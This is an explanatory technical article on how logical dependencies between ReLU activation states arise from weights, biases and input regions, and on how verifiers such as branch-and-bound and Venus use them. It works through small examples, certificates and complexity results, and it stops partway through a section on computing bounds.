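# Logical dependencies between ReLU activation states and their use in neural network verification

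## What is an activation state, and why must a verifier search over states?

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about every input in a region at once, such as that no small change to a photograph alters the label a classifier gives it. Testing cannot prove such a statement because the region holds infinitely many inputs. Most of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. On any single input, each ReLU neuron is therefore either active or inactive, and a verifier has to work out whether some combination of these states leads to a bad output. Many combinations never occur in a given network because its weights link the neurons' states. A link such as "if this neuron is active, so is that one" is called a dependency, and a verifier that finds dependencies has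 fewer combinations to search.

### Networks, states and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then outputs h = max(0, z), which is the ReLU function. The output layer normally has no ReLU. In a classifier, it gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Verification starts after training, so the weights and biases are fixed and only the input varies.

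A neuron's activation state, which many papers call its "phase", is active if its pre-activation z is positive and inactive otherwise. The states of all neurons on one input form that input's activation pattern. Papers differ on how to classify z = 0. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) count it as inactive, whereas *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) counts it as active. The choice doesn't change the network's output, since max(0, 0) is zero, and from here on zero counts as inactive. Linear solvers usually work with non-strict inequalities, so for them z = 0 belongs to both cases.

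As a small example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. The output layer gives label A a constant score of 1.2 and label B a score of h₂ − h₁. At the input (0, 0), neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active, so label B scores 0.5 and the network outputs label A.

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a set of forbidden outputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem as determining whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. Such an input is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

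The standard example is local robustness. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Robustness tends to be harder to prove for larger δ. They tested networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Around one test point, their verifier proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but needed 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. For the small network, robustness at (0, 0) with δ = 1 means that h₂ − h₁ never reaches 1.2 when both inputs are in [−1, 1].

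### Why the states carry the difficulty

Given the complete activation pattern, every active neuron obeys h = z with z ≥ 0, and every inactive one obeys h = 0 with z ≤ 0. These conditions are linear, so the network is a single linear function plus a constant on the set of inputs with that pattern. For example, if both neurons of the small network are active, label B scores (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 1 for every such input. When linear inequalities also describe the region and the forbidden outputs, the query under a given pattern is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

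A verifier does not know the pattern in advance. If n neurons have open states, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, and a verifier that tries them one by one may have to solve 2ⁿ linear programs. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns if all the states are open.

Some of this computation is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every query unless P = NP. They build a logical formula out of neurons. A single ReLU can compute "or" on three zero-or-one inputs through the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 if none is. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, a classic hard problem about such formulas.

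Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The original argument that the problem lies in NP relied on guessing an input and running it through the network, but it did not show that a suitable input with a short enough description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every neuron and solve the linear program that remains. The hard part of the problem is therefore choosing the states, because once they are fixed, the input can be found in polynomial time. They also show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Restricting the shape of the network helps much less, since the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

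### Bounds and stable neurons

The allowed range of inputs usually fixes many of the states. The method that takes the least computation to find them is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer. To get the lower bound l of a pre-activation, the verifier multiplies each incoming value by its weight, using the lowest possible value where the weight is positive and the highest where it is negative, then sums the products and adds the bias. The upper bound u comes from the opposite choices. In the small network with both inputs in [−1, 1], neuron 1 has l = −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 and u = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Neuron 2 has bounds −1.5 and 2.5.

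A neuron is stable if u ≤ 0, which makes it inactive throughout the region, or if l > 0, which makes it active throughout. Otherwise it is unstable, as both neurons are here. (Verifiers also treat l = 0 as stably active, because the output then equals z throughout the region.) Stability depends on the region. If δ is 0.2 instead of 1, neuron 1 has bounds −0.9 and −0.1 and neuron 2 has bounds 0.1 and 0.9, so both are stable. Label B's score is then x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 0.9, and the proof needs no search.

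"Unstable" describes a neuron's computed bounds, which may be looser than its true range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each neuron in the first hidden layer when the input region is a box, because the inputs vary independently. In later layers, the bounds may not be exact. In the small network, h₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and h₂ in [0, 2.5], so interval arithmetic bounds label B's score by 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. No input makes h₂ that large while h₁ is zero, and the true maximum is 1. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) attributes this looseness to interval arithmetic treating each neuron separately and ignoring the dependencies between them.

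Even so, the method, with slower linear-programming bounds for the neurons it leaves open, fixes the states of many neurons. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for robustness, on regions that let each pixel change by up to 0.1. On average, only about 121 neurons per region remained possibly unstable, and a query took 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture but different robust training had about 546 such neurons and took 136 seconds. The exponent that matters is therefore the number of unstable neurons, although 2¹²¹ linear programs are still far too many to solve one after another.

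### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Instead of listing the patterns, a verifier can put all of them into one problem, a mixed-integer linear program. This is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities give h = 0, the second then gives z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which always holds because z ≥ l. When a = 1, the second and fourth give h = z, the first then gives z ≥ 0, and the third adds no restriction. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. For neuron 1, the last two are h₁ ≤ 1.5a₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2.5(1 − a₁).

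This is usually called the big-M encoding, after an older version that used one very large constant M in place of l and u. Katz and colleagues gave such a version to the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved three of eight test queries quickly and ran out of time on the rest. Tight constants make a large difference. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate bounds l and u with a single symmetric M for each neuron, the average search grew from about 2 subproblems to 1,279. The encoding also requires finite bounds, which exist whenever the query limits every input to a finite range.

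Solvers rarely attack the whole-number condition head-on. They first relax it, letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the third and fourth inequalities then leaves

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

which together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z describes a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in the plane of z and h. For a single neuron with known bounds this is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. It is still a good deal larger than the graph. At z₁ = 0 the true output of neuron 1 is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 1.5 × 2.5 / 4 = 0.9375.

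A relaxation contains every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. If the relaxed problem contains no violation, the network has none either, but any violation it does contain may be spurious. For the small network, label B's maximum score in the relaxed linear program is 1.5625, reached where x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. This is a tighter bound than the 2.5 from interval arithmetic, but it is still above 1.2, so the query remains undecided.

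### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and makes two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It bounds the output in each, discards a subproblem if the bounds rule out a violation, and splits again if they do not. The search ends if it finds a real counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) built a family of such algorithms on the mixed-integer formulation and showed that earlier verifiers were special cases. One earlier design, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), combined a linear approximation of the network with a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false constraints, which chose the states. According to *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), the best verifiers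 that can settle every query, given enough time, still use branch and bound.

On the small network a single split is enough:

- **Neuron 1 active.** Now x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, so z₂ is at least 1 and neuron 2 is active as well. Label B scores exactly 1, below 1.2, and the verifier discards this half.
- **Neuron 1 inactive.** Now x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and h₁ = 0. Neuron 2 is still unstable, but z₂ is at most 1, so label B again scores at most 1 and this half goes too.

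The network is therefore robust at (0, 0) with δ = 1. The proof did not require deciding the state of neuron 2 in the second half. Branch and bound typically saves work in this way.

Splits on deeper networks are often less even. Duong and colleagues trace a run on a network with four hidden neurons, where the property holds once the computed margin between two outputs is positive. The first bounds give a margin of −0.1663. Linear programming then tightens the bounds. This shows that one neuron is stably active and raises the margin to −0.0942. The verifier then splits a second neuron. The margin rises to 0.0001 in the inactive half, which can be discarded, but only to −0.0941 in the active half, which needs another split.

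Katz and colleagues report that on the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. The search was far smaller than 2³⁰⁰ cases but still large. One property took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four others.

There are 2ⁿ patterns only if each neuron can be active or inactive whatever the states of the others. In the small network, only three of the four patterns are possible, because neuron 1 active with neuron 2 inactive would need x₁ + x₂ to be both above 0.5 and at most −0.5. The search discovered that neuron 2 had to be active only after it had split on neuron 1 and fixed it as active. Davis and Wu look for such forced states deliberately and record them for use elsewhere in the search. In the big-M encoding, a₁ and a₂ are separate variables, and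 the rule that a₁ = 1 requires a₂ = 1 is only implicit, through the inputs that the two neurons share.

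## Which relations follow from the weights and biases when the input is unrestricted?

In the small network, neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 2 is inactive. This follows from the weights and biases alone, so it holds for all real x₁ and x₂, not just those in the box [−1, 1]. For neurons in the first hidden layer, there is an exact test for every relation of this kind. From the second layer on, simple comparisons of coefficients still prove some relations but miss others.

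### Half-spaces in the first layer

A first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ has pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ on input x. The equation zᵢ = 0 defines a hyperplane in the input space, which is a line when there are two inputs. The neuron is active in the half-space on one side of this boundary and inactive in the half-space on the other. An activation pattern of the layer corresponds to one half-space for each neuron, and it occurs if these half-spaces have a point in common. In the small network, the boundaries are the parallel lines x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = −0.5, which divide the plane into three regions, one for each pattern that occurs.

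In such a partition, a few states often determine the rest. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) mapped the regions into which a trained network with two inputs and 20 neurons divides a square. One region had only four of the 20 neurons' lines as edges, so inside the square the states of those four neurons determine the other 16. To find a region's edges, they reverse one of its inequalities at a time and use a linear program to check whether the new system has a solution. If it has none, the other neurons' states imply the original state of the neuron whose inequality was reversed.

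### A certificate that a combination cannot occur

The same idea works for any combination of states. Let sᵢ be 1 if neuron i should be active and −1 if it should be inactive. The combination then needs an input x with

sᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) > 0 for every neuron i in the combination.

These inequalities have no common solution if and only if there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, with

Σ λᵢsᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢsᵢbᵢ ≤ 0.

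This is a version of Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The multipliers serve as a certificate, because anyone can confirm by addition that the combination is impossible. If some x satisfied all the inequalities, multiplying each by its λᵢ and adding them up would give a positive total, since no term is negative and at least one is positive. But the weights cancel, so x drops out and the total is Σ λᵢsᵢbᵢ, which is at most zero.

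The converse, that an impossible combination always has a certificate, follows from linear programming duality. The primal program maximises a margin t subject to sᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) ≥ t for every i, and t ≤ 1. The strict inequalities have a solution exactly when the maximum is positive. The dual program minimises Σ λᵢsᵢbᵢ + μ over nonnegative λᵢ and μ with Σ λᵢsᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢ + μ = 1, and its minimum equals the primal maximum. If the combination is impossible, this value is zero or less, so the dual solution has Σ λᵢsᵢbᵢ ≤ −μ ≤ 0. Its λᵢ cannot all be zero, because μ and the minimum would then both be 1. Solving one linear program therefore gives either an input that realises the combination or a certificate that no input does.

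Three neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 can never all be active at once. With multipliers 1, 1, 1, the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero and the biases sum to −1, so the pre-activations always sum to −1 and cannot all be positive. Any two of the neurons can be active together, as the inputs (1, 1), (1, −3) and (−3, 1) show for the three pairs. Each pair can take all four combinations of states, so there is no dependency between any two neurons. The only relation is the clause "at least one of the three is inactive". If the last bias is +1 instead of −1, the pre-activations sum to 1 and the impossible combination is the one with all three inactive.

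The strict inequalities leave out inputs where a pre-activation is exactly zero, which count as inactive. In an example adapted from *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex* (Itskov, Kunin and Rosen, 2018), neurons with pre-activations x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ are all inactive at the origin and nowhere else, so the strict test rejects a pattern that does occur. Itskov and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the boundaries are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at a point than if they were placed at random. Every pattern that occurs then does so throughout a region with positive volume. Even without general position, a verifier can safely skip a pattern that occurs only at a single point, because that point also lies on the edge of neighbouring regions, whose formulas give the same network output there.

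### How many neurons a relation needs

For two neurons, the certificate requires λ₁s₁w₁ = −λ₂s₂w₂. Their weight vectors must therefore be parallel, unless one of them is zero and that neuron never changes state. Suppose w₂ = c·w₁ with c positive. Then z₂ = c·z₁ + (b₂ − c·b₁). If b₂ ≥ c·b₁, neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is. Otherwise, neuron 1 is active whenever neuron 2 is. In the small network, c is 1 and the biases are −0.5 and 0.5, which gives the familiar rule that neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is. If c is negative, the active sides face in opposite directions, and the two neurons are either never both active or never both inactive.

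Exactly parallel weight vectors are rare unless they are designed into the network. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) proves that, for networks without biases, the first-layer weights are in general position except on a set of zero volume. If there are at least two inputs, then with probability one, weights drawn from a continuous distribution have no parallel pair. Training would have to make two weight vectors exactly parallel to produce one.

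*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses weights that create such dependencies. In one of its constructions, each neuron computes the difference of two coordinates. The neurons for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both active. Similarly, x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁ add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the three neurons are never all active. In general, the k neurons for x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, …, xₖ − x₁ cannot all be active together. This forbidden combination is minimal, because without the last neuron the others are all active whenever x₁ > x₂ > … > xₖ.

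A minimal forbidden combination in the first layer has at most d + 1 members, where d is the number of inputs. This follows from Helly's theorem, which states that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no common point, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have none. The theorem applies because half-spaces are convex. The longest loop reaches this limit, since it has n neurons and fixing one of the n coordinates at zero leaves n − 1 free inputs. Froese and colleagues combine Helly's theorem with duality to find a forbidden subset of at most d + 1 members in polynomial time. This is possible because the dual program above has d + 1 equations, so a solution at a corner of its feasible set has at most d + 1 nonzero variables.

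If the weight vectors are linearly independent, they cannot cancel unless all the multipliers are zero, so no certificate can rule out an activation pattern, and every pattern occurs for some input. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as neurons. A first layer with 512 neurons on 784-pixel images typically meets the condition, so all 2⁵¹² patterns occur. Many of the inputs that produce them have pixel values that no image could have, which is why restricting the input to a region brings relations back.

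### How few patterns occur when there are few inputs

With fewer inputs than neurons, most patterns are impossible. A theorem of Thomas Zaslavsky from 1975, which Pan and Srikumar (2016), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, apply to neural networks, gives the number of regions that n hyperplanes in general position create in d dimensions:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Other positions give fewer regions. For the three neurons above, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 of the eight patterns, as it should.

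The first hidden layer of the aircraft networks has 50 neurons and five inputs. Of the 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) combinations of active and inactive neurons, at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936 correspond to a region of the input space, or roughly one in 475 million.

A verifier that looked only for dependencies between two neurons would find none in this layer, even though almost every pattern is impossible. In general position, any five of the weight vectors are independent, so any five neurons can take all 32 combinations of states. By the same formula, any six neurons can take 63 of their 64 combinations. There are 15,890,700 ways to choose six neurons out of 50, and each choice contributes one clause with six members. By Helly's theorem, those clauses account for every impossible pattern in the layer.

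*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes the boundary of a neuron in a later layer as a "bent hyperplane". It is flat while the states in earlier layers stay the same, and it can bend where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. A later layer can therefore split each region formed by the earlier layers. An upper bound by Montúfar, cited in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), multiplies the counts for the separate layers. For six layers of 50 neurons on five inputs, the shape of the aircraft networks, the bound is about 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns, out of 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

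Hanin and Rolnick argue that typical networks stay far below such worst-case bounds. With random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most (T·N)ᵈ/d!, where N is the total number of neurons, d the number of inputs, and T a constant that depends on the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T. They also use a heuristic argument to estimate that the whole input space has about Nᵈ/d! regions. By that estimate, an untrained network with the shape of the aircraft networks would have around 300⁵/120, or 2 × 10¹⁰, patterns.

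Their experiments suggest that training changes the number of regions little. In digit classifiers, the number in two-dimensional slices of the input space began near N²/2 and stayed close to it over 20 epochs. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where more regions should help. The number rose from about 4,608, but only by a small constant factor.

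Whether the patterns are "surprisingly few" depends on the number of inputs. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ per unit of volume, which rules out no patterns. This is true of a classifier with 96 hidden neurons and 784 pixels. The slices show how many patterns a single plane passes through, and the full input space may contain vastly more.

### Later layers receive nonnegative inputs

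From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs h are the outputs of other ReLUs, so they are never negative. Because of this, neurons' activation states can be related even when their weights are not parallel.

Some relations concern a single neuron. If all its weights and its bias are zero or negative, it is never active. If its weights are zero or positive and its bias is positive, it is always active. If the bias is instead zero, the pre-activation may be zero, but the ReLU still passes it through unchanged, as *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) proves for every nonnegative input.

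Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, take the signs further. If a neuron's bias is zero or negative, something has to push its pre-activation above zero, so at least one active neuron in the previous layer must feed it through a positive weight. If the bias is positive, the neuron can be inactive only if at least one active neuron feeds it through a negative weight. With the binary variables from the mixed-integer encoding, where wᵢₖ is the weight from neuron k to neuron i, the two conditions are

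- aᵢ ≤ Σ aₖ over all k with wᵢₖ > 0, if bᵢ ≤ 0
- 1 − aᵢ ≤ Σ aₖ over all k with wᵢₖ < 0, if bᵢ > 0

If the sum is empty, the neuron never changes state. If it has one term, the condition is a dependency between two neurons in neighbouring layers. But in a wide layer with mixed signs, the sum has dozens of terms, and at least one of the corresponding neurons is usually active.

Their experiments support this. For digit classifiers with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers, they used these conditions to compute an upper bound on the number of patterns. The new bound closed 73 percent of the gap between the best earlier bound and the exact count when the first layer had a single neuron, and 98 percent when the second layer did. When both layers had at least eight neurons, it closed at most 1 percent.

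### Comparing two neurons in the same layer

Magnitudes give a sharper test than signs. Let i and j be two neurons in the same later layer, and suppose that some positive λ satisfies wⱼ ≥ λwᵢ in every component and bⱼ ≥ λbᵢ. Then

zⱼ − λzᵢ = (wⱼ − λwᵢ)·h + (bⱼ − λbᵢ) ≥ 0,

because no part of the right-hand side can be negative. So zⱼ ≥ λzᵢ, and if i is active, j is active too. Neuron j can be said to dominate neuron i.

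For example, let wᵢ = (1, −2), bᵢ = −1, wⱼ = (3, −1) and bⱼ = 0. The first weights require 3 ≥ λ, the second require −1 ≥ −2λ, and the biases require 0 ≥ −λ. Any λ from 0.5 to 3 satisfies all three. With λ = 1, the difference zⱼ − zᵢ is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, which is at least 1 for nonnegative h. The two weight vectors are not parallel, so the dependency would fail if h could be negative. At h = (−1, −2), for instance, zᵢ is 2 and zⱼ is −1.

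Finding λ takes one pass over the weights. Each component gives an upper or lower limit on λ, and the test succeeds if some positive value satisfies all of them. Other kinds of dependency can be tested the same way by changing signs. For example, if λwᵢ + wⱼ ≤ 0 in every component and λbᵢ + bⱼ ≤ 0, then neurons i and j are never both active.

The domination test loosens one condition of the earlier certificate. When h cannot be negative, the weighted sum of the weight vectors doesn't have to be zero; it only needs to have no positive components. The test therefore finds every implication from "i active" to "j active" that holds for all nonnegative h, provided that each neuron is active for some of those h and inactive for others.

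In wide layers it will still rarely succeed, because neuron j must have a positive weight wherever neuron i has one. If the signs were independent coin flips, each input would break this rule with probability 1/4, and a pair with 50 inputs would obey it with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about six in ten million. A layer of 50 neurons has only 2,450 ordered pairs, so probably none would obey it. The signs of trained weights are not independent and random, but they would need a lot of structure to make such pairs common.

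Giusti and Itskov (2013), in *A no-go theorem for one-layer feedforward networks*, studied the same geometry as a model of neurons in the brain. They show that with weights of mixed sign and negative biases, a layer with nonnegative inputs can have any prescribed collection of maximal groups of neurons that are active together, where a group is maximal if no larger such group contains it. But if each input coordinate has outgoing weights of only one sign, a restriction known in neuroscience as Dale's law, then some input vector activates every neuron that can be active at all, so no two of those neurons are mutually exclusive.

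### Why the comparison misses dependencies in a deep network

Domination is sufficient for a dependency in a deep network but not necessary, because the earlier layers usually cannot produce every nonnegative h. For example, suppose the small network has a second hidden layer with z₃ = h₁ − 1 and z₄ = h₂ − 1. If neuron 3 is active, then h₁ > 1, so neuron 1 is active. This gives h₂ = h₁ + 1 > 2, so neuron 4 is also active. The domination test fails here because, with w₃ = (1, 0) and w₄ = (0, 1), it would require 0 ≥ λ. The dependency would break at h = (2, 0), but no input produces that h.

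The implication from neuron 3 to neuron 4 is an exact dependency, meaning it holds for every input. A dependency is detected if a particular sound test proves it, so every detected dependency is exact. However, the domination test does not detect this implication.

Helly's bound also fails after the first layer, because the inputs that activate a later neuron need not form a convex set. Consider a network with one input x and two first-layer neurons that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to |x|. In the second layer, let neuron p have pre-activation |x| − 1, neuron q max(0, x) − 0.5 and neuron r max(0, −x) − 0.5. Neuron p is active when x < −1 or x > 1, and this set is not convex. If p is active, q or r must be active, so p active, q inactive and r inactive is a forbidden combination. It is minimal because any two of these states can occur together. It has three members, whereas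 a minimal forbidden combination in a first layer with one input has at most two.

Neurons q and r are also never both active. A single layer cannot produce this arrangement, in which exactly one of q and r is active whenever p is. In Giusti and Itskov's explanation of a general version of this case, the active set of p would have to be convex and also split into two separate open parts.

An exact test for later layers must account for the activation patterns in earlier ones. Once those patterns are fixed, each later pre-activation is again linear in x. To check whether i active implies j active in the second layer of an aircraft network, one could solve a linear program for each first-layer region to search for a point with zᵢ > 0 and zⱼ ≤ 0. There are at most 2,369,936 such regions, so this is slow but feasible. Each further layer can multiply the number of regions.

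### Exact dependencies are as hard to decide as verification

No method can avoid this growth in every case unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network f with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output is positive for some real input x. They start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights, and give each node i an input xᵢ. They then let f(x) be the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which takes two neurons per edge to compute. If x is 1 on some group of nodes and 0 on the rest, f(x) is the total weight of the edges leaving the group. They show that f is positive somewhere exactly when some group has a positive total, and that deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete.

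A procedure that decided dependencies exactly would answer this question too. Add a separate input y to the network, along with a first-layer neuron that outputs max(0, y). Then create two neurons in the second hidden layer with

zᵢ = f(x) + max(0, y) and zⱼ = max(0, y).

The dependency "i active implies j active" holds exactly when f is never positive. If f is never positive, zᵢ > 0 requires max(0, y) > 0, so j is active too. If f(x) is positive for some x, setting y = 0 makes i active and j inactive. Both neurons change state in either case, so the difficulty does not come from neurons whose state is constant. Conversely, a verifier can decide any dependency by treating "zᵢ > 0 and zⱼ ≤ 0" as the forbidden output. Deciding dependencies and verifying networks are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

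Froese and colleagues show that verification stays hard even when the input is restricted to any fixed set that contains a small ball.

Having few inputs helps if the network is also shallow. For a network with d inputs, k hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer, listing all regions takes about nᵏᵈ steps times a polynomial factor. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that this running time is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the depth can grow, verification remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer.

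## Which pairwise dependencies appear once the input is confined to a region?

Confining the input to a region creates dependencies that the weights and biases alone do not imply. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let two first-layer neurons have pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.5.

The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not parallel, so over the whole plane the two neurons take all four combinations of states. Inside the box, both pre-activations range from −3.5 to 0.5, so both neurons are unstable, but they are never both active. Neuron 1 is active only near the corner (1, 1), and neuron 2 only near the corner (1, −1). If both were active, the sum z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 3 would be positive, which requires x₁ > 1.5, but x₁ is at most 1 in the box.

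### Boundaries that do not cross inside the region

The two neurons' boundaries, x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ = 1.5, cross at (1.5, 0), outside the box. All four combinations of states occur around a crossing point, so two neurons whose boundaries cross in the interior of the region have no dependency. If the boundaries do not meet inside the region, they divide it into three pieces, so one of the four combinations does not occur.

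If the box is [−δ, δ] in both coordinates, this dependency exists only for δ between 0.75 and 1.5. Up to δ = 0.75, both neurons are stably inactive. Above δ = 1.5, the crossing point is inside the box and all four combinations occur.

With more inputs, the boundaries can meet in more places. Two lines in the plane cross at one point, but two hyperplanes in the space of 784-pixel images share a flat set of 782 dimensions, and they cross inside the region if it contains any part of that set. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) let every pixel vary from black to white and report that most first-layer boundaries often intersected inside that box. A robustness query usually covers a tiny part of the box, so more of the crossings fall outside the query's region.

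### Four kinds of dependency

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) bases a verifier called Venus on these relations. It defines a dependency as a pair of unstable neurons such that once the first becomes stable, the second does too. Because stability depends on the computed bounds, so does whether a pair counts as a dependency. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) restates the idea in terms of inputs. One state depends on another if it holds for every input in the region that produces the other, which is an exact dependency in the sense used here.

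There are four kinds, one for each combination of states that two neurons i and j could fail to take. To detect them within a layer, Botoeva and colleagues look at the inputs where one of the two pre-activations is zero. Their Lemma 1 uses the sign of each pre-activation at the inputs where the other is zero:

| Dependency | Impossible combination | zᵢ where zⱼ = 0 | zⱼ where zᵢ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
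| i active ⇒ j inactive | both active | negative | negative |
| i inactive ⇒ j active | both inactive | positive | positive |
| i active ⇒ j active | i active, j inactive | negative | positive |
| i inactive ⇒ j inactive | i inactive, j active | positive | negative |

"Negative" means the upper bound is below zero, and "positive" means the lower bound is above zero. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all activation patterns. Its contrapositive also holds, so if neuron i being active forces neuron j to be active, then j being inactive forces i to be inactive.

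In the example with two corners, z₁ lies between −2 and −1 wherever z₂ = 0, and z₂ has the same range wherever z₁ = 0. Both ranges are negative, so the two neurons are never both active. The test also finds the dependency in the small network from earlier, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. In that network, z₁ is −1 where z₂ = 0, and z₂ is 1 where z₁ = 0, so neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is.

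### Why the test is sound

Neurons i and j cannot both be active in the region if zᵢ is negative wherever zⱼ = 0 and zⱼ is negative wherever zᵢ = 0. To prove this, suppose some input A makes both neurons active. Neuron j is unstable, so the region also contains an input B with zⱼ = 0, and zᵢ is negative at B. The straight line from A to B stays inside the region because the region is convex. Along this line zᵢ changes from positive to negative, so it is zero at some point C before B. But zⱼ falls steadily from a positive value at A to zero at B, so it is still positive at C. This contradicts the assumption that zⱼ is negative wherever zᵢ = 0, so A cannot exist.

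The other three rows follow after reversing the sign of one or both pre-activations. (If a pre-activation is exactly zero at A, the conditions in the table rule out A directly.)

The converse also holds for the first layer. Suppose the two boundaries do not meet in the region. The part of the region where zⱼ = 0 is convex, and zᵢ is never zero there, so zᵢ has the same sign throughout it. Likewise, zⱼ has one sign wherever zᵢ = 0 in the region. The two signs always match exactly one row of the table, so a verifier with the exact bounds finds a dependency for every pair of unstable first-layer neurons whose boundaries do not meet there.

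### Getting the bounds right

Botoeva and colleagues propose computing these bounds with interval arithmetic, but the result depends on how the verifier uses the equation zⱼ = 0. If the verifier ignores the equation, the upper bound of z₁ in the example stays at 0.5 and the test fails.

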